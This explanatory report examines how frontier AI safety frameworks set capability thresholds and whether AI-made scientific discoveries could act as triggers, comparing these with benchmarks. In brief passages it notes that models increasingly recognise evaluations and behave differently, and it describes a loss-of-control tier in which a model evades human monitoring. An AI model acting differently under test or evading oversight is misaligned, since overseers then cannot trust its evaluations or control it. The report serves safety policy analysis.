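# Scientific discovery milestones as triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks

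## What are capability thresholds, and what would a discovery trigger be?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company ties the safeguards around its models to what those models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one, and other developers have followed. The frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the company has committed to applying those stronger safeguards.

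Someone then has to judge whether a given model has reached that level. Companies have relied mainly on expert opinion and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. AI systems now also produce original research. If an AI proves an open mathematical conjecture or finds a better way to train AI models, the company could treat this as evidence that the AI is near or past a threshold. A discovery trigger would be a rule that requires the company to act on such an event.

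### The if-then structure

Frameworks share a conditional form, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to implement them.

The primer's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. X is the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The advice must be good enough to give that person a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the company to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make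 up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

The ideal test of whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold would be to give it to amateurs and ask them to build a chemical or biological weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat, and question sets in chemistry and biology. The question sets are the cheapest of these and were the most common in 2024, but they least resemble building a weapon.

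The structure is only a few years old. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, formulated it in early 2023 with advice from Paul Christiano and others, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, *Responsible Capability Scaling*). A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five parts of a good policy: limits on ability, protections, evaluations that catch warning signs promptly, a response that can include a pause, and accountability. That November, Anthropic's chief executive described an "if-then structure" for each of the company's safety levels in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. OpenAI published its framework in December, and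 by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish one.

METR argued that if-then commitments should suit people who disagree about the danger. People who expect dangerous abilities soon should also expect safeguards soon, while people who think the worry is overblown should expect development to continue. METR added that this requires accurate evaluations, so the case for if-then commitments depends on how good the evidence is that a threshold has been crossed.

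In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) later set out criteria for choosing thresholds, which he calls tripwire capabilities. He wanted each candidate to connect to a plausible threat, call for safeguards that are hard to build, carry very high potential damage (such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion), guide the design of tests, and possibly emerge soon. He proposed six candidates, two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber operations, one on persuasion and one on automated AI research. Karnofsky discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic to work on its policy, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Much of the theory behind these commitments therefore comes from people close to the companies they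 would bind.

### Four types of threshold

A framework can set thresholds for other things as well as capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, distinguishes four types of threshold.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. The Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter. Risk thresholds cap the estimated probability and size of harm. US aviation regulators, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI lacks the accident record that would make such estimates reliable. Capability thresholds are more closely related to harm than compute thresholds and easier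 to measure than risk thresholds, and they have become the usual choice. An outcome threshold is crossed if a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of a predefined set of intolerable outcomes.

A discovery trigger belongs with capability thresholds. A proof or a new training method is an outcome in the everyday sense, but it is harmless, and it matters to a safety framework because it is evidence of what the model can do. The trigger would change the evidence used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not the threshold itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a threshold has been crossed as an open question.

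### Threshold, indicator and trigger

Discussions of frameworks often confuse thresholds, indicators and triggers. A threshold is a level of ability that people fear. An indicator is observable evidence about whether a model has that ability. A trigger is an indicator that obliges the company to act once the company observes it.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, make a similar separation with tools from nuclear power and aviation. They start from a risk tolerance, choose a measurable risk indicator, set a level for it, and pair that level with a required strength of safeguard. In an example they label fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a stated grade of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. To find the right tasks and levels, they propose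 asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Experts could answer the same sort of question about discoveries.

A usable trigger needs an indicator, a level, an action and a judge. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, proposes one with all four. Development would halt when METR's "time horizon" passed two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

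Automated AI research is a threshold that can have several indicators. Karnofsky describes the feared ability as either AI that can do all the tasks of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or AI that by any mechanism dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024. The leading teams then had at most a few hundred researchers each, and a model that could do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Painter gives another reason to watch for this ability, which is that once AI systems can improve themselves, a company can no longer say with confidence what else its models can't do.

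One indicator is a benchmark score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists performance on AI research tasks first among its fourteen proposed metrics and treats it as an early sign. But existing tests mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals and slow, messy feedback. A rising score can therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

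Staff surveys provide evidence closer to everyday work. Researchers might report how much faster they work with AI, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Anthropic asked its staff a question of this kind about its model Claude Opus 4.5. The answers are subjective. People may overrate a model while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it, and they may leave out a task entirely once they stop thinking of it as part of their job.

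The third indicator is a discovery made by an AI, such as a training method that is new to the field and that an AI devised and tested. None of the fourteen metrics counts such discoveries. The closest is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, which would show the combined effect of many discoveries but not what they were or who made them.

### What counts as a discovery milestone

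A discovery milestone is a new research result, produced wholly or largely by an AI, that people take as evidence of the AI's ability. It differs from a benchmark task because the result is new, whereas somebody usually already knows the answer to a benchmark task. A discovery milestone could take at least three forms.

A framework could name one problem, such as a particular open conjecture, whose solution would be the trigger. This trigger would be clear, especially in mathematics, where the statement to prove is usually exact. But it would depend on a single case. A model may solve the problem through an unexpected trick, or fail to solve it despite already being dangerous.

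A discovery trigger could instead require a number of results of a given quality, say five in a year that specialists judge good enough for a leading journal. Luck affects a count less than it affects a single discovery, but the framework then needs graders and a standard that does not drift as such results become common.

A trigger could also be any sufficiently important result in a named field. This form can match the threshold most closely. A discovery in machine learning bears directly on automated AI research, while a theorem in number theory bears on it only if skill in one kind of research carries over to another. Karnofsky relies on a similar link in the opposite direction when he treats ability in AI research as an early indicator of general research ability. His reasons are that developers train for it, experiments give quick feedback and little of the work is physical. Mathematics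 shares the last two features, so it is uncertain which ability will arrive first.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator appears before the feared ability is fully present, and a lagging indicator appears only afterwards. The distinction matters because safeguards take time. Campos and colleagues point out that strong protection against model theft can take so long to build that work on it should start before the final training run.

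OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a leading and a lagging indicator in its highest threshold for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a research agent of superhuman skill. The lagging indicator is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time the lagging indicator is visible, fast automated research has been under way for months. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company began preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

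Whether a discovery leads or lags depends on the ability it is meant to indicate. An AI's proof of a hard theorem lags behind the mathematical skill that produced it, since somebody had to apply that skill and others had to check the result. The same proof may still come well before AI can run a whole research programme. Companies can move any trigger earlier by leaving a buffer, so that the obligation starts when the evidence suggests that an ability is near. They can do this with a benchmark by choosing a lower score or easier tasks. A discovery trigger would need a lesser result, which is difficult to choose because researchers are often poor judges of how hard an open problem is until someone has solved it.

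### False alarms, misses and ruling out

A trigger can fail by firing when a model lacks the ability (a false alarm) or by not firing when the model has it (a miss). False alarms cost money, cause delays, and lead people to ignore the next one. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. In 2023, METR already doubted that anyone could build measures that reliably caught early signs "while not constantly sounding false alarms".

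Benchmark results and discoveries can each overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model may pass a benchmark because it memorised similar tasks, or fail because the testers gave it poor tools and prompts. It may make a discovery through a narrow strength that does not extend to the ability of concern, or make none because nobody gave it a suitable problem.

The two error rates determine how much an observation should change the odds that a model has the ability. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the chance of the observation if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of the observation if it doesn't. The table applies the rule to a set of fairly easy prerequisite tasks and to a discovery milestone. It starts from even odds, and the chances in its second and third columns are invented for illustration.

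| Observation | Chance if the ability is present | Chance if it is absent | Probability of the ability if observed | Probability of the ability if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the prerequisite tasks | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Model makes a milestone discovery within six months | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

Failure on the easy tasks is strongly reassuring, but success on them is only weak evidence of the feared ability. A discovery is strong evidence of that ability, though six months without one barely lowers the estimate. The 95% figure depends heavily on the assumption that models without the ability would make such discoveries only 2% of the time. If the rate were 20%, because a human partner supplied the key idea or because developers tried thousands of problems, the 95% would fall to 67%, about the same as for passing the easy tasks.

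Ruling out an ability therefore requires different evidence from showing that a model has it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, calls for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do and that the model under test cannot do, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor might make with fine-tuning and tools. Under the template, developers publish the scores below which they feel confident that a model has not reached the threshold, and the scores they would expect from a model that has. If a model scores between the two, the company cannot tell from the results whether it has reached the threshold.

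More models now fall into that space. Painter warned in early 2025 that it was getting harder to argue from inability, and suggested that some "ifs" might have to rest on usage data or incident reports. In 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" cyber abilities at its highest level, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet that threshold.

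Like Painter's alternatives, a discovery milestone records what a model did outside a test. The absence of a discovery is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so the milestone cannot rule that capability out. But one clear discovery would refute a company's claim that its model is incapable of original research, even if it fell well short of showing that AI can automate a research team.

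### Four tests for an indicator

One question in comparing benchmark scores with discoveries is whether each measures the ability that the threshold is about. Benchmarks test a simplified version of research, while a discovery is real research but may be in a field that isn't relevant to the threshold.

A company can run a benchmark before it releases a model, but a discovery can serve as a trigger only after it has happened and others have confirmed that it is correct and new.

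It can be hard to tell how much of a discovery is the model's own work. Many benchmarks test a model working alone, but people often choose the problem, steer the search and supply the earlier results behind a discovery. Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty with gains in computing efficiency, which may come from better algorithms, better data or greater scale.

Capability tests and discovery triggers can both be gamed. Developers can train models on test questions, and models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Discoveries are harder to fake, but companies can easily withhold them. Companies now have strong reasons to advertise their discoveries, but a trigger that imposed extra requirements after each one would weaken those reasons.

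## What do the companies' frameworks use as triggers?

A company can describe a dangerous level of AI by a model's abilities, effects or achievements. An ability is something a model could do if someone set it to work, such as replacing a research team. An effect is a change that results from using the model, such as faster progress in AI. An achievement is a specific thing a model has already done, and discovery milestones are one kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for automated AI research by abilities and effects. New discoveries appear mainly in the cyber and biological thresholds, as something a model could make or help to make.

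### Replacing the researchers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) includes a threshold for automated research "in key domains". It covers AI that could do all the work of a large, leading research team, or speed that work up enormously, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The company's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it thinks AI systems are probably strongest there and because other fields are harder to assess. It also says that faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other dangers in the policy very quickly.

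Anthropic will consider the threshold met if a model passes either of two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could substitute for its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of 5. The second is a test of acceleration, described below. Both tests cover only AI research. A system that automated the development of new batteries would fit the threshold's general description but pass neither test. Discoveries in energy or robotics could therefore provide evidence about the part of the threshold that Anthropic does not yet evaluate.

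Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can completely replace "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or at least one, and the threshold is much lower if one is enough. The cost condition is tighter than Anthropic's factor of 5, since few people would call four times the cost comparable.

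OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The leading indicator for Critical is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI doesn't specify which tasks the agent must do, at what cost, or which scientists it must surpass. Evidence such as a list of the agent's original results could give the phrase a definite meaning.

A model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Although this definition mentions a human job, it describes the model's effect on how much the staff get done. To apply it, OpenAI has to estimate how much an extra engineer for each researcher would have added in 2024, then judge whether the model adds as much now.

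### Speeding up AI progress

Anthropic's acceleration test requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

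To illustrate the doubling, the company supposes that in a normal year developers train models with 3 times as much computation as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 3 times as effective. Together these give an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling the overall pace of progress is a demanding standard. If computation still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). An AI that speeds up only algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple its pace to double the overall pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

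By the same figures, even a training method that the whole field would regard as a landmark could leave the company far below its threshold. Suppose an AI devised a method that halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Combined with a normal year's gains, it would raise the effective scale-up from 9 to 18 times. AI systems would need to make slightly more than three discoveries of that size in a year, in addition to the normal gains, to reach the threshold of 81.

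Anthropic concedes that its doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February 2026 version of its framework described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress holds steady or slows down, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that whatever is holding progress back may continue to offset the help from AI, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

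The July change matters for discoveries because AI systems could come to make most of a company's discoveries without accelerating progress, if new ideas become harder to find at about the rate that AI gets better at finding them. The company might still cross the threshold by the replacement test, but a count of AI discoveries would rise long before the pace of progress did.

Google DeepMind also has a level for acceleration. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. This is a lagging indicator because a model reaches the level only after the speed-up has happened. Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially". The previous version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), uses the same wording.

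OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical includes the most figures. The indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted in May 2026, argues that this indicator would be triggered only after about three years' worth of progress. That figure assumes that "several months" means six and that progress jumps straight from the normal pace to five times that pace and stays there.

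On those assumptions the figure is slightly too high. Six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. If "several months" means three, it is 15 months. But the assumption of a sudden jump, which the critic presents as charitable to OpenAI, lowers the figure by a larger amount. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, it would average three times normal, and three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the six months began, for a total of five and a half years' worth.

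By Anthropic's illustrative figures, six months at the normal pace brings an effective scale-up of 3 times, and six months at five times the pace brings 243 times. The critic points out that Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, which would bring 9 times in six months. Anthropic can also act on a doubling that it expects, whereas OpenAI's lagging indicator has to be observed in how long a new generation takes.

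The critic's other main complaint is that nobody can measure the fivefold speed-up. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. The critic cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, of how long better algorithms take to halve the computation needed for the main phase of training. The 95% range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the highest value is about 3.2 times the lowest. Much recent progress comes from later phases of training, where measurement is worse, and the critic suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the margin of error.

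The quoted range does not support that suggestion by itself. Suppose a company measured the pace of progress before and after a speed-up, with independent errors of the size Epoch AI reports. A true fivefold acceleration would usually appear as between 2 and 11 times, which is clearly faster than before. A true doubling would usually appear as between 0.9 and 4.5 times, which the company could not reliably distinguish from no change. Anthropic's lower threshold would give an earlier warning, but it would be harder to measure reliably than OpenAI's.

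Other parts of OpenAI's framework partly address the complaint about lateness. The leading indicator is meant to detect the ability before the acceleration appears, and the High level is meant as an earlier milestone. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, and to apply additional safeguards to models that it forecasts will become Critical. How much protection this gives depends on how well OpenAI can recognise a superhuman research agent, and it has published no criterion for doing so.

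The critic also objects that OpenAI evaluates itself. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The critic proposes replacing the red line with a halt once METR's time horizon passes two months. Two months is the critic's guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The time horizon measures performance on tasks, but the critic based the threshold on a research achievement.

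### Thresholds that describe discoveries

OpenAI's Critical levels for cyber and biological risk come closer to discovery milestones. A model reaches the cyber level if, with no person stepping in, it can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can invent new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only "a high level desired goal".

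Both routes involve finding something new, though OpenAI words them as abilities. A single zero-day would not be enough, because the definition requires exploits of every severity in many systems. This resembles a trigger that counts discoveries, except that OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many". When OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cyber in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* described the model in similar terms, as able to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems.

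The biological level also has two alternative criteria. The first is that an expert could use the model to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' most dangerous class. The second is that the model could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a known regulated biological threat or a new one without human intervention. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a well-funded team trying to create a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

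For cyber risk, a company can let a model look for unknown software flaws in a controlled setting, report them to the software's makers, and treat the results as evidence. No responsible company could wait for the equivalent discovery in biology, because that discovery would itself be the weapon. A biological trigger would have to rest on harmless discoveries that require similar skill, and someone would have to show that the skill was similar.

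OpenAI mentions discoveries most directly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework sorts models into risk tiers and gives examples for each. The examples for the highest biological tier include "Discovery of novel agents", and those for the highest cyber tier include autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI does not commit to moving a model to a higher tier when one of these events occurs.

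None of the three companies' threshold definitions uses an open problem, a theorem or a specific scientific result as a trigger. These companies are a quarter of the twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having published policies. The table classifies the thresholds most relevant to the comparison with discoveries.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Type |
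|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research (replacement) | Models could replace all research staff at a cost within a factor of 5 | Ability |
| Anthropic, automated research (acceleration) | AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation | Effect, or forecast of an effect |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model helps as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Effect |
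| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (leading) | The model is a superhuman research scientist | Ability |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (lagging) | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Effect |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or invent and carry out new attacks | Ability to make discoveries |
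| OpenAI, biological, Critical | The model can help an expert develop a new threat, or produce a known or new one by itself | Ability, in part to make discoveries |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any AI research team at comparable cost | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Effect |

### From evidence to action

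The three frameworks contain few triggers in the strict sense. Under each one, a company must act when its own decision-makers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, and they may weigh many kinds of evidence in reaching that conclusion.

OpenAI's automated tests come closest to a fixed trigger. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chooses in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. If they are above it, the group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. OpenAI bases the decision on "the totality of available evidence", and its leadership can reject the group's recommendation. A discovery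 could be part of that evidence, but the group does not have to consider it.

In its document for regulators, OpenAI also accepts that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though a model that passes them may not have reached it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

Anthropic once relied more on fixed tests. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company decided that this level did not call for those safeguards and reduced it to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. In the same revision it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained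 that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The same objections would apply to using a named discovery as a trigger. A company might pick a conjecture and find, once a model had proved it, that the proof had little bearing on the danger.

Of the three, Google DeepMind leaves the most room for discoveries in AI research to count as evidence. It reasons that for most risks, attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing, so its tests must be conservative. But it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort than Google into accelerating AI research, so it may use its own record of speeding up that research as evidence, alongside evaluations. A training method invented by one of its models would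 fit in that record.

The company also has "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind said it could base alerts for AI research on its own progress rather than on test scores. In the 2026 version, alerts for any critical level can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. After an alert, the company must assess the model and draw up a response. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold.

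Companies vary a good deal in what they do after deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its September 2026 announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as work in progress.

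Google DeepMind recommends progressively stronger security for its acceleration and automation levels, but can accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate. It requires safeguards on use before external release or high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

Under Anthropic's framework, a model over the research threshold counts as "highly capable", and outside experts must review the company's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in particular circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Its 2026 rewrite of the framework separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

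A discovery trigger added to any of these frameworks would have the consequences already attached to the threshold. It could stop development at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it might lead mainly to an external review.

### Thresholds written for regulators

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and partly for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The document serves as OpenAI's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks under the California law, and as the public summary of a safety and security framework under the European code. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document, because it does not want its own policy to cover every legal obligation.

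OpenAI's legal document covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. The document includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Yet the document defines its highest cyber and biological tiers the same way the framework defines its Critical levels, so a model must be just as capable to reach the top tier.

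Self-improvement changes more, because it has no tiers of its own in the legal document and falls under "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. To reach the top tier, a model must be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, work by itself for long periods, and be stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control. No tier refers to the pace of AI progress, so the fivefold test appears only in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

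## How well have benchmark scores worked as triggers?

Benchmarks let a company test every model the same way before release. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such tests can be inexpensive. It gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for about $116 in total, and the other agents solved 46, 34, 27 and 21. The problems and settings are public, so anyone can repeat the test on newer models, although developers may have trained those models on the problems.

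### Ruling an ability out

The easiest way to rule out an ability is to compare a new model with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of a model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one its developer has already judged safe to release. If danger rises with the score, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too, without knowing what score would make a model useful to someone building a weapon.

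Comparison with a more capable model works for models behind the frontier, but the most capable model has no such comparison. Its developer has to rely on prerequisite tasks, which are informative mainly when the model fails them. Once the model passes, the developer must find a harder test, use other kinds of evidence, or apply the safeguards as a precaution.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose benchmarks far from saturation. It also warns that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower than its predecessors on older tests. Experts then have to judge whether the new ability changes the risk.

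### How long a score stays useful

Frontier models have saturated difficult benchmarks quickly. Epoch AI meant Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to be exceptionally hard. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. The model missed one of the 41 private problems listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), if the 97.6% score covers that set.

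Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, has lasted longer. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

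These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a trigger based on such a score stays useful. A score below about 20% depends on a handful of problems, and one above about 80% depends heavily on the few hardest problems and on mistakes in the test. The table assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each month. Going from 20% to 80% takes four doublings of the odds, and on Tier 4 the odds doubled about every six weeks as they rose from 1:19 to 40:1.

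| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Months between | Estimated months from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% (with tools) | 22 | 17 |

A trigger set at 50% when the best model scored 20% would have fired after about three, four and nine months respectively. The estimates for Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam are probably somewhat low, because Epoch AI corrected many Tier 4 problems between the two scores and tools account for part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

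Older tests stayed hard for longer. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that the best models scored 5% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, when it appeared in 2021 and 94.8% in 2024. Scores on Tier 4 rose slightly more in less than half the time.

A company could keep up by revising its triggers. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so changing a threshold score every six months is feasible. It is harder to know whether the new score marks the same level of capability as the old one did.

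### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI introduced the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping: models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the tests reject correct solutions.

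OpenAI checked for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, by having GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

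Contamination raises scores, so it tends to cause false alarms. It also distorts comparisons, because a model that has seen more of the test looks more capable than one that has seen less.

Keeping problems private is a partial remedy. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of those withheld. It solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. The sample is small, but there is no sign that access helped.

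### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI also objected to SWE-bench Verified's tests. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that the description didn't mention. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A trigger set at 85% might have fired only for a model that had been exposed to the answers.

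Physics benchmarks had larger errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 308 apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks. Only 19 were the model's own errors. Defective questions or reference answers accounted for 194, and the other 95 came from graders that failed to recognise a correct answer in a different form.

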